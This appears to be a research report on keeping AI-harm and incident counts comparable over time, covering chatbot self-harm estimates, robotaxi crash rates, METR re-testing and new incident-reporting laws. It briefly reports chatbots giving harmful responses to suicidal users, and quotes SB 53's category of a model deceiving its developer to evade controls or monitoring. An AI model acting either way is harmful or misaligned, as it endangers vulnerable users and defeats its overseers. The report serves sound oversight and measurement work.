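No company or agency publishes the number of harmful conversations about self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues built a tier 2 estimate, mostly from figures for ChatGPT. They estimated the number of people in the US who use any chatbot in a given week, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied that number by 0.15 percent, the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

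Finally, they multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses, which they estimated at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. For one week in December 2025, the calculation gives 243 million × 0.0015 = 364,500 relevant conversations, about 29,000 (8 percent) of them harmful.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
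| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |

Harmful conversations increased, but relevant conversations increased faster, so harm per relevant conversation fell to (4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) = 0.56 of its 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues invert the division, writing 3/1.7, although their answer of 0.55 is nearly right. They classify the trend as mitigating.

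Many entries in the incident databases were not separate events, so it would be misleading to divide them by the number of relevant conversations. Doing so would give the opposite impression, that chatbots had become two to three times as harmful. Of the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database, three were safety tests and three were general accounts, including one about OpenAI's own statistics. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general accounts from the OECD's 77 matches, only three individual cases remained, compared with one for 2024.

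They assumed that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, and simulated many random combinations within those ranges. The resulting weights are 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

These weights are not plain probabilities. Under the published formula, harm per conversation falls in about 82 percent of the simulated combinations and rises in about 14 percent, ignoring changes of less than about 5 percent. The method treats only the difference, about 68 percent, as classifiable and labels the rest unclassifiable. On these assumptions, the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation is about 82 percent, well above the 58.6 percent a reader might infer from the weights.

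### How much depends on one company

The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from the assumed shares of undesired responses. The number of users and the 0.15 percent figure affect harm and exposure equally, so errors in them cancel out in the ratio. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, which adds unwarranted uncertainty here. The remaining uncertainty is in the response shares, which come from OpenAI's tests.

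OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. So the true harmful share was probably well below 60 percent, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high. The trend would still be right if the tests overstated the error rate by the same factor in both years, but they may not have. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says OpenAI built such tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, and a new model has more room to improve on those cases than in ordinary conversations.

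OpenAI's other evidence on these assumed shares is mixed. The shares imply that undesired responses fell by 87 percent between GPT-4o, an older model, and the October version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers found a drop of only 52 percent. If the harmful share had dropped by 52 percent in August 2025 and stayed there, harm per conversation would have fallen to about 0.71 of its 2024 level. But OpenAI estimates that undesired responses in actual use fell by 65 percent after it updated GPT-5, close to the 60 percent drop that Mengesha and colleagues assumed for October.

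They also applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80 to 60 percent over the two years, while Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users. If chatbots with a third of all users had not improved, the 0.56 would become about 0.7, or about 0.8 when combined with the clinicians' smaller improvement. Harm per conversation falls under all these assumptions, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

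The yearly totals also obscure a drop in the second half of 2025. Calculated by month, the same figures give about 640,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 and about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses changes within a period. Their conclusion that total harm is increasing is correct for the yearly totals, but by their own inputs, harm had stopped increasing before the year ended.

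### When reporting bias does not cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out between periods. If the reporting probability is *p*₁ in the first period and *p*₂ in the second, then

recorded growth = real growth × (*p*₂ / *p*₁)

The biases cancel only if the two probabilities are equal. Mengesha and colleagues therefore require "a fixed measurement protocol", which incident records often lack.

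NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on conventional reports. If a carmaker learns of 20 percent of its reportable crashes one year, then improves its data collection and learns of 30 percent the next, and reports all the crashes it learns of, its reported crashes will rise by 50 percent even if the number of reportable crashes stays the same.

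| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Recorded crashes | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Miles driven | 100 million | 120 million | +20% |
| Real crashes per million miles | 10 | 8.3 | −17% |
| Recorded crashes per million miles | 2 | 2.5 | +25% |

The number of crashes is flat, but the crash count shows a 50 percent increase. Dividing by miles does not correct this, because the error is in the count itself. An analyst would classify the trend as escalating when it is mitigating.

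When people report only a few percent of incidents, a small change in the share they report can distort the trend. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8 percent of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 7.2 percent, complaints would rise by half. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI did rise by about half, from 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. There is no evidence that victims became more willing to complain, but we can't rule that out from the complaint count alone.

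Company statistics have the same weakness. OpenAI warns that conversations about suicide are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users have such a conversation, and OpenAI's software detects all of them but also flags five others by mistake. The reported share is 0.15 percent. If an updated version flags 10 by mistake, the reported share rises to 0.20 percent, and these conversations seem to have become a third more common.

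The uncertainty ranges don't solve this problem, because an analyst who trusts a source will choose a narrow range. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of only about 10 percent in the crash counts, despite the rule change in June 2025, and arrived at a weight of 91 percent for mitigating. The table shows the weights recalculated for different shares of crashes that the new rules might exempt.

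| Share of crashes exempt from 16 June 2025 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (as published) | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 30% | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 50% | 43% | 46% | 11% |

### Missing mileage

Exposure records have gaps too. The US crash order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Initial Data Release Advanced Vehicle Technologies* noted that manufacturers hold this information. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) because doing so would change the order's focus and the burden on companies. The planned permanent regulation may close the gap, since NHTSA said it would consider requiring fleet numbers and miles travelled, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting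 Requirements for Automated Driving*.

For now, researchers depend on what companies choose to publish. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles. Waymo does not publish the miles it drives with a human at the wheel, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for its supervised tests.

Mengesha and colleagues needed mileage for all companies, but an industry association's running total stopped at 145 million miles in May 2025. They estimated the total through December by dividing Waymo's mileage, which its milestones imply was about 170 million, by Waymo's share of the market. For that share, they averaged two figures, Waymo's 49 percent of the association's miles and its 68 percent of federal crash reports. However, a company's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as its competitors, and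 crash rates are calculated partly to find out whether it does.

| Assumed Waymo share | Miles driven by all companies in 2025 | Crashes per million miles | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 | −54% |
| Average of the two (published) | 187 million | 5.4 | −42% |
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 | −21% |

Errors in crash counts and mileage can also combine. With a Waymo share of 68 percent and half of all crashes exempt under the new rules, the crash rate would have risen by about 9 percent.

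Breaking mileage down by city requires another guess. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* divides Waymo's recent miles among four cities in proportion to all the miles Waymo had driven in each by the end of 2025. This gives 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. But Waymo began driverless service in Phoenix years before it did in Austin, so Austin's share of recent miles was probably larger than its share of the total, and the real difference in crash rates is probably smaller.

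California requires companies to report their mileage every year, but the mileage data that Abraham and colleagues used cover only December 2020 to November 2024, or 48 of the 128 months in their vehicle series. For earlier months, they had to classify raw counts. Over the 48 months, the number of incidents was flat and incidents per million miles fell, but not statistically significantly (*p* = 0.274). They conclude that growing deployment, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, especially because their incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which matches California's collision records poorly.

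Missing mileage data can create a false trend break even if the crash count is complete and accurate. Suppose a fleet has 50 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 100 crashes in 20 million miles the next, but nobody publishes the second year's mileage. An analyst who reuses the first year's mileage will calculate 10 crashes per million miles instead of five, so the crash rate will seem to have doubled when it hasn't changed.

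Collecting mileage is feasible, even for privately owned cars with driver assistance. MITRE (2025), a US research organisation, pooled data from several manufacturers, which had gathered some of the mileage remotely and some during dealer visits. The manufacturers' methods varied and changed over time, but the safety results agreed with earlier studies.

For many other AI harms, nobody measures exposure, so researchers substitute something they can count, as the OECD does with AI news. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, a kind of bookmark on a code-sharing site, for eight open-source tools, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. But the index doesn't reflect how many videos each person makes, which can range from one to thousands, and it omits paid services with no public code.

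Three of the five worked cases that Mengesha and colleagues present for their monitoring method are unclassifiable: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. In the data they used for cyberattacks, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data, and no source counts failed attacks.

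## Reporting designs that keep counts comparable

Analysts who correct a series after a break often have to guess at something the organisation collecting the reports could have recorded at the time. For example, nobody measured what share of robotaxi crashes became exempt from the US crash order in June 2025. Agencies that compile death records and unemployment figures have dealt with such breaks for decades, and organisations that collect AI incident reports could copy several of their methods.

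### Coding the same deaths twice

A parallel run applies the old and the new method to the same period, so the difference between the results measures the effect of the change. US health statisticians did this when they moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which sets the rules for assigning a cause to each death. The new revision applied to deaths from 1999 on. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) estimated the effect of the switch from a large sample of 1996 death certificates that coders had classified under both revisions. The CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation* calls this bridge coding.

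The result for each cause of death is a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to a cause under the new revision / deaths assigned to it under the old revision

Both numbers come from the same certificates, so a change in how many people die cannot affect the ratio. A ratio above 1 means the new revision assigns more deaths to that cause, as the State of Michigan explains in its notes on death statistics. To compare 1998 with 1999, an analyst multiplies the 1998 figure by the ratio.

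The comparability ratio for septicaemia, a severe blood infection, was 1.19. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* lists 376 septicaemia deaths for 1999 and an adjusted count of 379 for 1998, which implies an original 1998 count of about 318.

| Septicaemia deaths in Wisconsin | 1998 | 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | about 318 | 376 | +18% |
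| With 1998 adjusted to the new revision | 379 | 376 | −1% |

The apparent rise came entirely from the new classification. The department also calculated a 95 percent range of 375.3 to 382.7 for the adjusted count, and concluded that septicaemia deaths had not changed substantially. But that range covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. A yearly count of this size also varies by chance by about 38 in either direction (1.96 × √376), so the figures cannot show whether the underlying risk changed by a few percent.

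The CDC warns that the ratios may not suit individual age, race or sex groups, because the mix of causes differs between them. Types of AI incident would pose the same problem. Suppose a parallel run finds that a new definition doubles the number of deepfake incidents, from 50 to 100, and leaves vehicle incidents at 150. The overall ratio is 250 / 200 = 1.25. An earlier year had 10 deepfake incidents and 190 vehicle incidents. Under the new definition, that year's total would have been 210, but applying the overall ratio gives 250. The analyst therefore needs a separate ratio for each type.

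Coding records twice takes staff time, but a sample is often enough. If an agency checks 200 old crash reports and 140 meet a new threshold, it can estimate that 70 percent of the old reports would still count, give or take about 6 points. The agency has to collect the details needed for this check before the old kind of report stops arriving. In 2025, NHTSA could have kept the old crash threshold for three more months and added a checkbox for crashes that would soon be exempt. Companies would have had to file some reports of little use to defect investigators, but analysts would now know the size of the break.

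### A parallel run that misled

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. In January 1994 the survey switched to a new questionnaire and more modern ways of collecting answers. A parallel survey had tested the new methods from July 1992 to December 1993 on a separate sample about one fifth the size of the main one. According to BLS, the 1993 comparison indicated that the new methods would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.45 percentage points.

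That estimate was much too high, as later analysis put the effect on the overall rate close to zero. An analyst who had subtracted 0.45 points from every rate after January 1994 to correct for the effect would have created a false break.

Unlike the death-certificate study, which compared two codings of the same deaths, the unemployment comparison used two different groups of households. The unemployment result therefore combined the effect of the new methods with any difference between the groups. Polivka and Miller (1995), in *The CPS After the Redesign*, describe a parallel survey in two phases. In the second phase, after the main survey had switched to the new methods, the parallel sample switched to the old ones.

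Exchanging the methods makes it possible to separate the two effects. Let *m* be the effect of the new methods and *s* the amount by which the parallel sample gives a higher rate than the main sample under either method. The difference between the parallel and main surveys is then

first phase: *m* + *s*

second phase: *s* − *m*

The method effect, *m*, is half the difference between the first phase's gap and the second's. If the parallel survey is 0.45 points higher in the first phase, that result alone doesn't show whether the sample or the methods caused the gap. The sample explains all of it if the survey is also 0.45 points higher in the second phase, which makes *m* zero, and the methods explain all of it if the survey is instead 0.45 points lower.

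The smaller sample also made the parallel survey's margin of error roughly √5, or 2.2, times as wide as the main survey's. In the same month that the questionnaire changed, the main survey also adopted new population totals, based on the 1990 census and adjusted for people the census had missed, as Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb describe in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*. An agency can recalculate old results with new population totals, but it can't go back and ask last year's households the new questions.

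If an AI incident database gives a new set of rules to a new editor, and that editor accepts 30 percent more incidents than a colleague using the old rules, the cause could be the rules or the editor. Having both editors apply both sets of rules to the same stories would separate the two effects, but it would require four readings of each story.

### Reports that nothing happened

A nil report is a required statement that nothing reportable happened. In disease surveillance, it lets health officials tell a clinic with no cases from one that has stopped reporting. In polio surveillance, for example, health facilities regularly report how many children they have seen with sudden limb weakness, even if the number is zero, and officials can follow up with any facility that sends nothing.

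Suppose 20 AI companies have to report incidents every month, and five of them stop in June.

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| 15 companies that keep reporting | 45 | 45 |
| 5 companies that stop | 25 | no reports |
| **Total** | 70 | 45 |

The total falls by 36 percent. If six of the 15 companies had no incidents in June and nil reports are optional, 11 companies file nothing that month, and an analyst cannot tell which of them had no incidents. Compulsory nil reports reduce the number of missing companies to five, so the analyst can compare the other 15 with their own figures for May and find no change.

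The US crash order required companies to file every month until NHTSA dropped that requirement in June 2025. The agency has also told a limited number of companies that they need not report at all because they are not currently doing anything the order covers. A company missing from the newest data may therefore have had no reportable crash, left the business, never heard about a crash, or failed to file.

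Monthly statements from all 106 companies would total 1,272 a year, and a statement that nothing happened doesn't help investigators find a defect, so dropping these statements made sense for their purposes. But a one-line form would have taken little effort and preserved most of the benefit for anyone following the trend.

A more serious limitation of nil reports is that a company can honestly file one while its detection system is broken. They also would not have exposed a fault like Tesla's, which hid some crashes while reports of others kept arriving, because there was no gap in reporting to notice. The form would be more useful if it also included how much the company had examined. For example, the number of conversations scanned would distinguish a company that found no incidents in 10 million conversations, which is evidence of safety, from one that scanned none, which suggests its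 scanning has stopped.

### A frozen core of severe incidents

An agency can also keep a trend comparable by fixing the definition of a narrow set of severe incidents and counting them separately from a wider set that it is free to redefine. Airbag deployments have served roughly this purpose in the US crash-reporting order, which let Waymo keep comparing its airbag deployment figures with those of human drivers after June 2025.

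Many industries already have separate reporting rules for severe incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that reporting is generally mandatory for serious harm. For example, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Voluntary channels collect reports of near misses and other problems.

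For AI, the core might consist of deaths and hospital admissions in which an AI system played a direct part. Outcomes that hospitals or courts already record are a good choice because outsiders can check them. Monetary thresholds work poorly unless the agency adjusts them for inflation. If prices rise 3 percent a year, damage that costs $744 to repair today will cost $1,000 in ten years, so a fixed $1,000 threshold would gradually include smaller crashes.

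The main cost is that severe incidents are rare. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. If the core has *n* incidents in the first year and *r* times as many in the second, the rise exceeds the usual 95 percent margin for chance when

*n* > 3.84 × (1 + *r*) / (*r* − 1)²

| Rise from one year to the next | Incidents needed in the first year |
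|---|---|
| 100% | 12 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 20% | 212 |

Even at these sizes, a real rise would reach the margin only about half the time. A small core could therefore show a doubling of fatal incidents fairly soon but might take years to show a 20 percent rise.

Freezing a definition also keeps any mistakes in it. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on state laws that excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An agency that had promised never to change its definition would have had to leave the loophole open, at least in the core definition.

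The more common objection is that a frozen definition misses new harms, which is a particular problem for AI. Wei and Heim list psychological manipulation, mental health harms and damage to civil liberties among the harms that traditional safety science did not anticipate. A core definition designed in 2015 around deaths and injuries from self-driving cars and industrial robots would have excluded voice-cloning scams, however common they became. The resulting flat count could have reassured people while these scams were spreading.

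Defining the core by outcome instead of technology reduces the problem, since a death counts whether a car or a chatbot contributed to it. The wider set can include much of what the core misses. When a new harm appears there, editors can define it and publish a second core that includes it, while continuing the first. If they run both for at least a year, analysts can calculate a comparability ratio.

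This answers most of the objection, but a new harm will still have no reliable trend in its early years, when people most want one, because definitions and search effort keep changing in the wider set. Some harms may never fit into a core. Paeth and colleagues point out that an AI system can harm a society through small effects on thousands of people that no one can observe in any individual case. For example, it is hard to decide whether to count a recommendation algorithm that reinforces inequality as one incident or many. Surveys and experiments measure such harms better than any incident count.

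### Dates, versions and archived copies

Several other safeguards take little effort, because they only require an organisation to keep information it already has. Each record should include the event date, the report date and the version of the definition that the editor applied. The organisation should also archive a copy of the whole dataset at regular intervals and publish a dated note whenever a rule, form or data source changes.

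NHTSA's crash data have most of these features. The files give the month of each crash and of the first report about it, number each later version of the report, and link reports that concern the same crash. The agency also keeps the pre-2025 files in an archive and lists what changed. However, it withholds the exact days, so a crash on 1 May reported on 31 May appears to have no delay, while a crash on 31 May reported the next day appears to have a delay of a month. If the agency is worried about identifying the people involved, it could publish the number of days between crash and report without giving either date.

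The submission date also stays the same when a company updates its report. If an update in September adds a hospital visit to a crash first reported in June, the date field still shows June. An analyst who counted June's injury crashes in July and again in October would get different totals and would need archived copies of the file to find out why.

The AI Incident Database offers downloadable snapshots, which allow fairer comparisons between years. An analyst could count the 2024 incidents in a snapshot from the end of 2025 and the 2025 incidents in one from the end of 2026. Each count would then include incidents added up to twelve months after the year ended. Stanford's published growth rates lack this adjustment.

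Labeling each version of a definition would help with future changes. Paeth and colleagues planned to bring the database's "issues" into line with what the OECD calls "hazards". Renaming the class won't change any counts, but if some entries also move between classes, analysts will need to know which ones. Shared terms don't guarantee comparable counts. According to the OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents* page, its definitions are meant to work across borders while letting each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

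A one-line note can keep readers from mistaking a regrouped category for a real increase. Michigan's death statistics, for example, include a footnote listing J10 to J18 as the codes used for pneumonia and influenza from 1999 to 2008.

### Samples that do not depend on reports

A survey that runs separately from the main reporting system can continue when that system stops. From 2020 to 2023, the UK's Office for National Statistics tested a random sample of households for COVID-19, whether or not anyone in them felt ill. When England ended free testing for most people in April 2022, reported cases became a much less reliable measure of infections, but the survey continued.

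A fixed panel of hospitals, schools or ordinary users could answer the same questions about AI incidents every few months. Researchers could also check the panel's cases against the official record to estimate the probability that an incident is reported. For example, if a panel of hospitals recorded 100 AI-related injuries each year, the estimate would be the percentage of those injuries that an agency also had on record.

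| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the agency's record | 300 | 200 |
| Injuries recorded by the hospital panel | 100 | 100 |
| Panel injuries that the agency also has | 60 | 40 |
| Estimated reporting probability | 60% | 40% |
| Estimated real injuries | 500 | 500 |

The agency's count falls by a third, but the estimated number of injuries stays at 500. The calculation assumes that injuries seen by the panel are as likely to be reported to the agency as any others. If doctors who report to the panel usually report to the agency too, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers would badly violate this assumption.

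A reporting system with good coverage can capture most cases of a harm, as aviation shows. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA, which draws on at least ten sources besides its main one. Air traffic control employees supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent that had also come from elsewhere. Combining so many sources requires matching duplicate reports, and losing a source can still cause a break in the trend.

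Another way to track the reporting probability is to survey victims about whom they told. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. If complaints to the government rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while the share of victims who tell the government rises from 10 to 15 percent, the estimated number of problems stays at 10,000. But the estimate is rough unless the survey is large. With 200 victims in the sample, a measured share of 10 percent could mean a true share of about 6 to 14 percent, which puts the first year's total between roughly 7,000 and 17,000.

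Most panels are too small to measure rare harms. If a scam affects 1 percent of the population each year, a panel of 5,000 people would include about 50 victims, enough to detect a large change. If a harm affects one person in 100,000, the same panel would include an average of 0.05 victims. Panel members may also become better than other people at recognising AI because they keep answering questions about it, so the organisers need to replace some of them regularly. The panel also needs its own budget and staff, since one funding lapse can stop several surveys at once, as the 2025 shutdown did.

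### Testing old models again

Tests of AI models give evidence about danger that does not depend on anyone reporting an incident, but their results can still jump when the test changes. The equivalent of a parallel run is to put older models through the new test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this in January 2026.

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon. Staff estimate how long each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to a model's results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a 60-minute horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour, however quickly the model itself works.

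In the revision, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. These are the published estimates for models with results under both versions:

| Model | Old estimate, minutes | New estimate, minutes | Change |
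|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Without the re-runs, readers would have compared old results with new ones. From o3 to GPT-5, for instance, the horizon grew by 47 percent on the old version and 77 percent on the new one. Comparing o3's result on the old version with GPT-5's on the new one would have shown growth of 128 percent.

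The trend became steeper because the horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20 percent faster progress, but a doubling time that is 21 percent shorter means a growth rate about 26 percent higher. Over a year, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

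The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines use the same old estimates for the earliest models. These shared estimates help keep the doubling time similar, which makes its stability less reassuring.

METR also checked whether the tasks or the software had caused the changes, by testing three models in all four combinations:

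| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

For o3, the new tasks account for the whole increase, because the new software lowered its result on the old tasks and barely affected it on the new ones. For GPT-4o, either change alone lowered the estimate to about 6 minutes. The margins of error are wide, but the table supports METR's view that the software had a fairly small effect overall. A developer that changed the tasks and software at once and tested only the final combination could not have separated their effects.

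Re-testing is possible only while the old models still work. METR produced new estimates for just 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, the oldest needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the best models to matter for the trend. Withdrawing a model affects this series in the same way that deleting old conversations affects an incident count. Developers could prevent that by giving testers continued access to retired models, although keeping them running costs money.

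A revised series can need further revision. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier ones less. The January estimates in the table predate it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction in a dated list of updates and offers the old series beside the current one. But an explanation on the same page still put GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, close to the original 138 minutes.

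Re-running models does not fix problems that both versions share. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error of a plausible size could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally does not change the growth rate. The January revision changed the growth rate more because the new tasks affected some models more than others.

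The unit of measurement may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth as models passed through the lower range probably comes from this uneven scale.

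The test is also less reliable for the newest models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Adding harder tasks will require another version of the test and another round of re-testing. A test of ability also can't replace a count of harm, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents or make more serious misuse possible.

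### Who should run the system

Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely both hold companies responsible and help people learn from mistakes. A company that expects a fine has a reason to withhold anything it is not required to report. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems. Regulators usually run compulsory reporting because they can enforce it. Agencies without that power tend to be better at attracting voluntary reports.

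The main example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from people who work in aviation. The FAA regulates airlines, so it handed the system to NASA, which does not. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

Wei and Heim are mainly interested in safety, but their division would also help keep counts comparable. A regulator could run the frozen core, with a fixed list of companies and compulsory nil reports, while a non-regulator collected everything else. The voluntary count would rise whenever reporters came to trust the system more, so it would be a poor measure of danger, though the reports would still be a good source of early warnings.

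The voluntary half might not work for AI. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined it. Wei and Heim think AI developers could be similarly reluctant, because they compete closely and already share little about their models. If few developers took part and their number kept changing, the counts would show the kind of breaks that the frozen core is supposed to avoid.

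Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid seeking reports that could make them look bad. An agency that decides when to change its definitions could, even without dishonesty, keep choosing changes that lower the count. Putting a separate statistical office in charge of the archive, the parallel runs and the notes on breaks would reduce that risk. The office would need access to the original reports, including confidential ones, because published summaries often omit the details needed to reapply an old definition.

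Another design choice is whether to collect all reports in one place. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and other emergencies and passes each one to the right agency. A similar centre for AI could record when each report arrived and spot duplicates early. But a funding lapse or software fault there could interrupt every official AI count at once.

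## How the new AI reporting laws will affect the record

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their most serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. These laws include some of the features that keep counts comparable but lack others, so the official counts will probably jump at times for reasons unrelated to harm.

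### Who must report what

The three state laws share most of their wording. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires these developers to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

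- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

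New York's version is the RAISE Act, whose reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same four categories. It takes effect in January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's reporting duties cover more kinds of AI. Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Article 55 was originally scheduled to apply from August 2025 and Article 73 from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so reports under Article 73 may start later, and at different times for different kinds of system.

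| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymised summary, from 1 January 2028 |
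| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Yearly anonymised summary, the first by 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | At most 15 days in general, less for deaths and the gravest disruptions | National authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |

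The state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, and in California and New York only they can be fined for not reporting. California's fines reach $1 million per violation. New York's reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

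All three states have a separate rule for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police. The laws don't specify whether the developer must then also file the ordinary report. If some developers think one notice is enough, the most urgent incidents could be missing from the state's count.

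### No official counts yet

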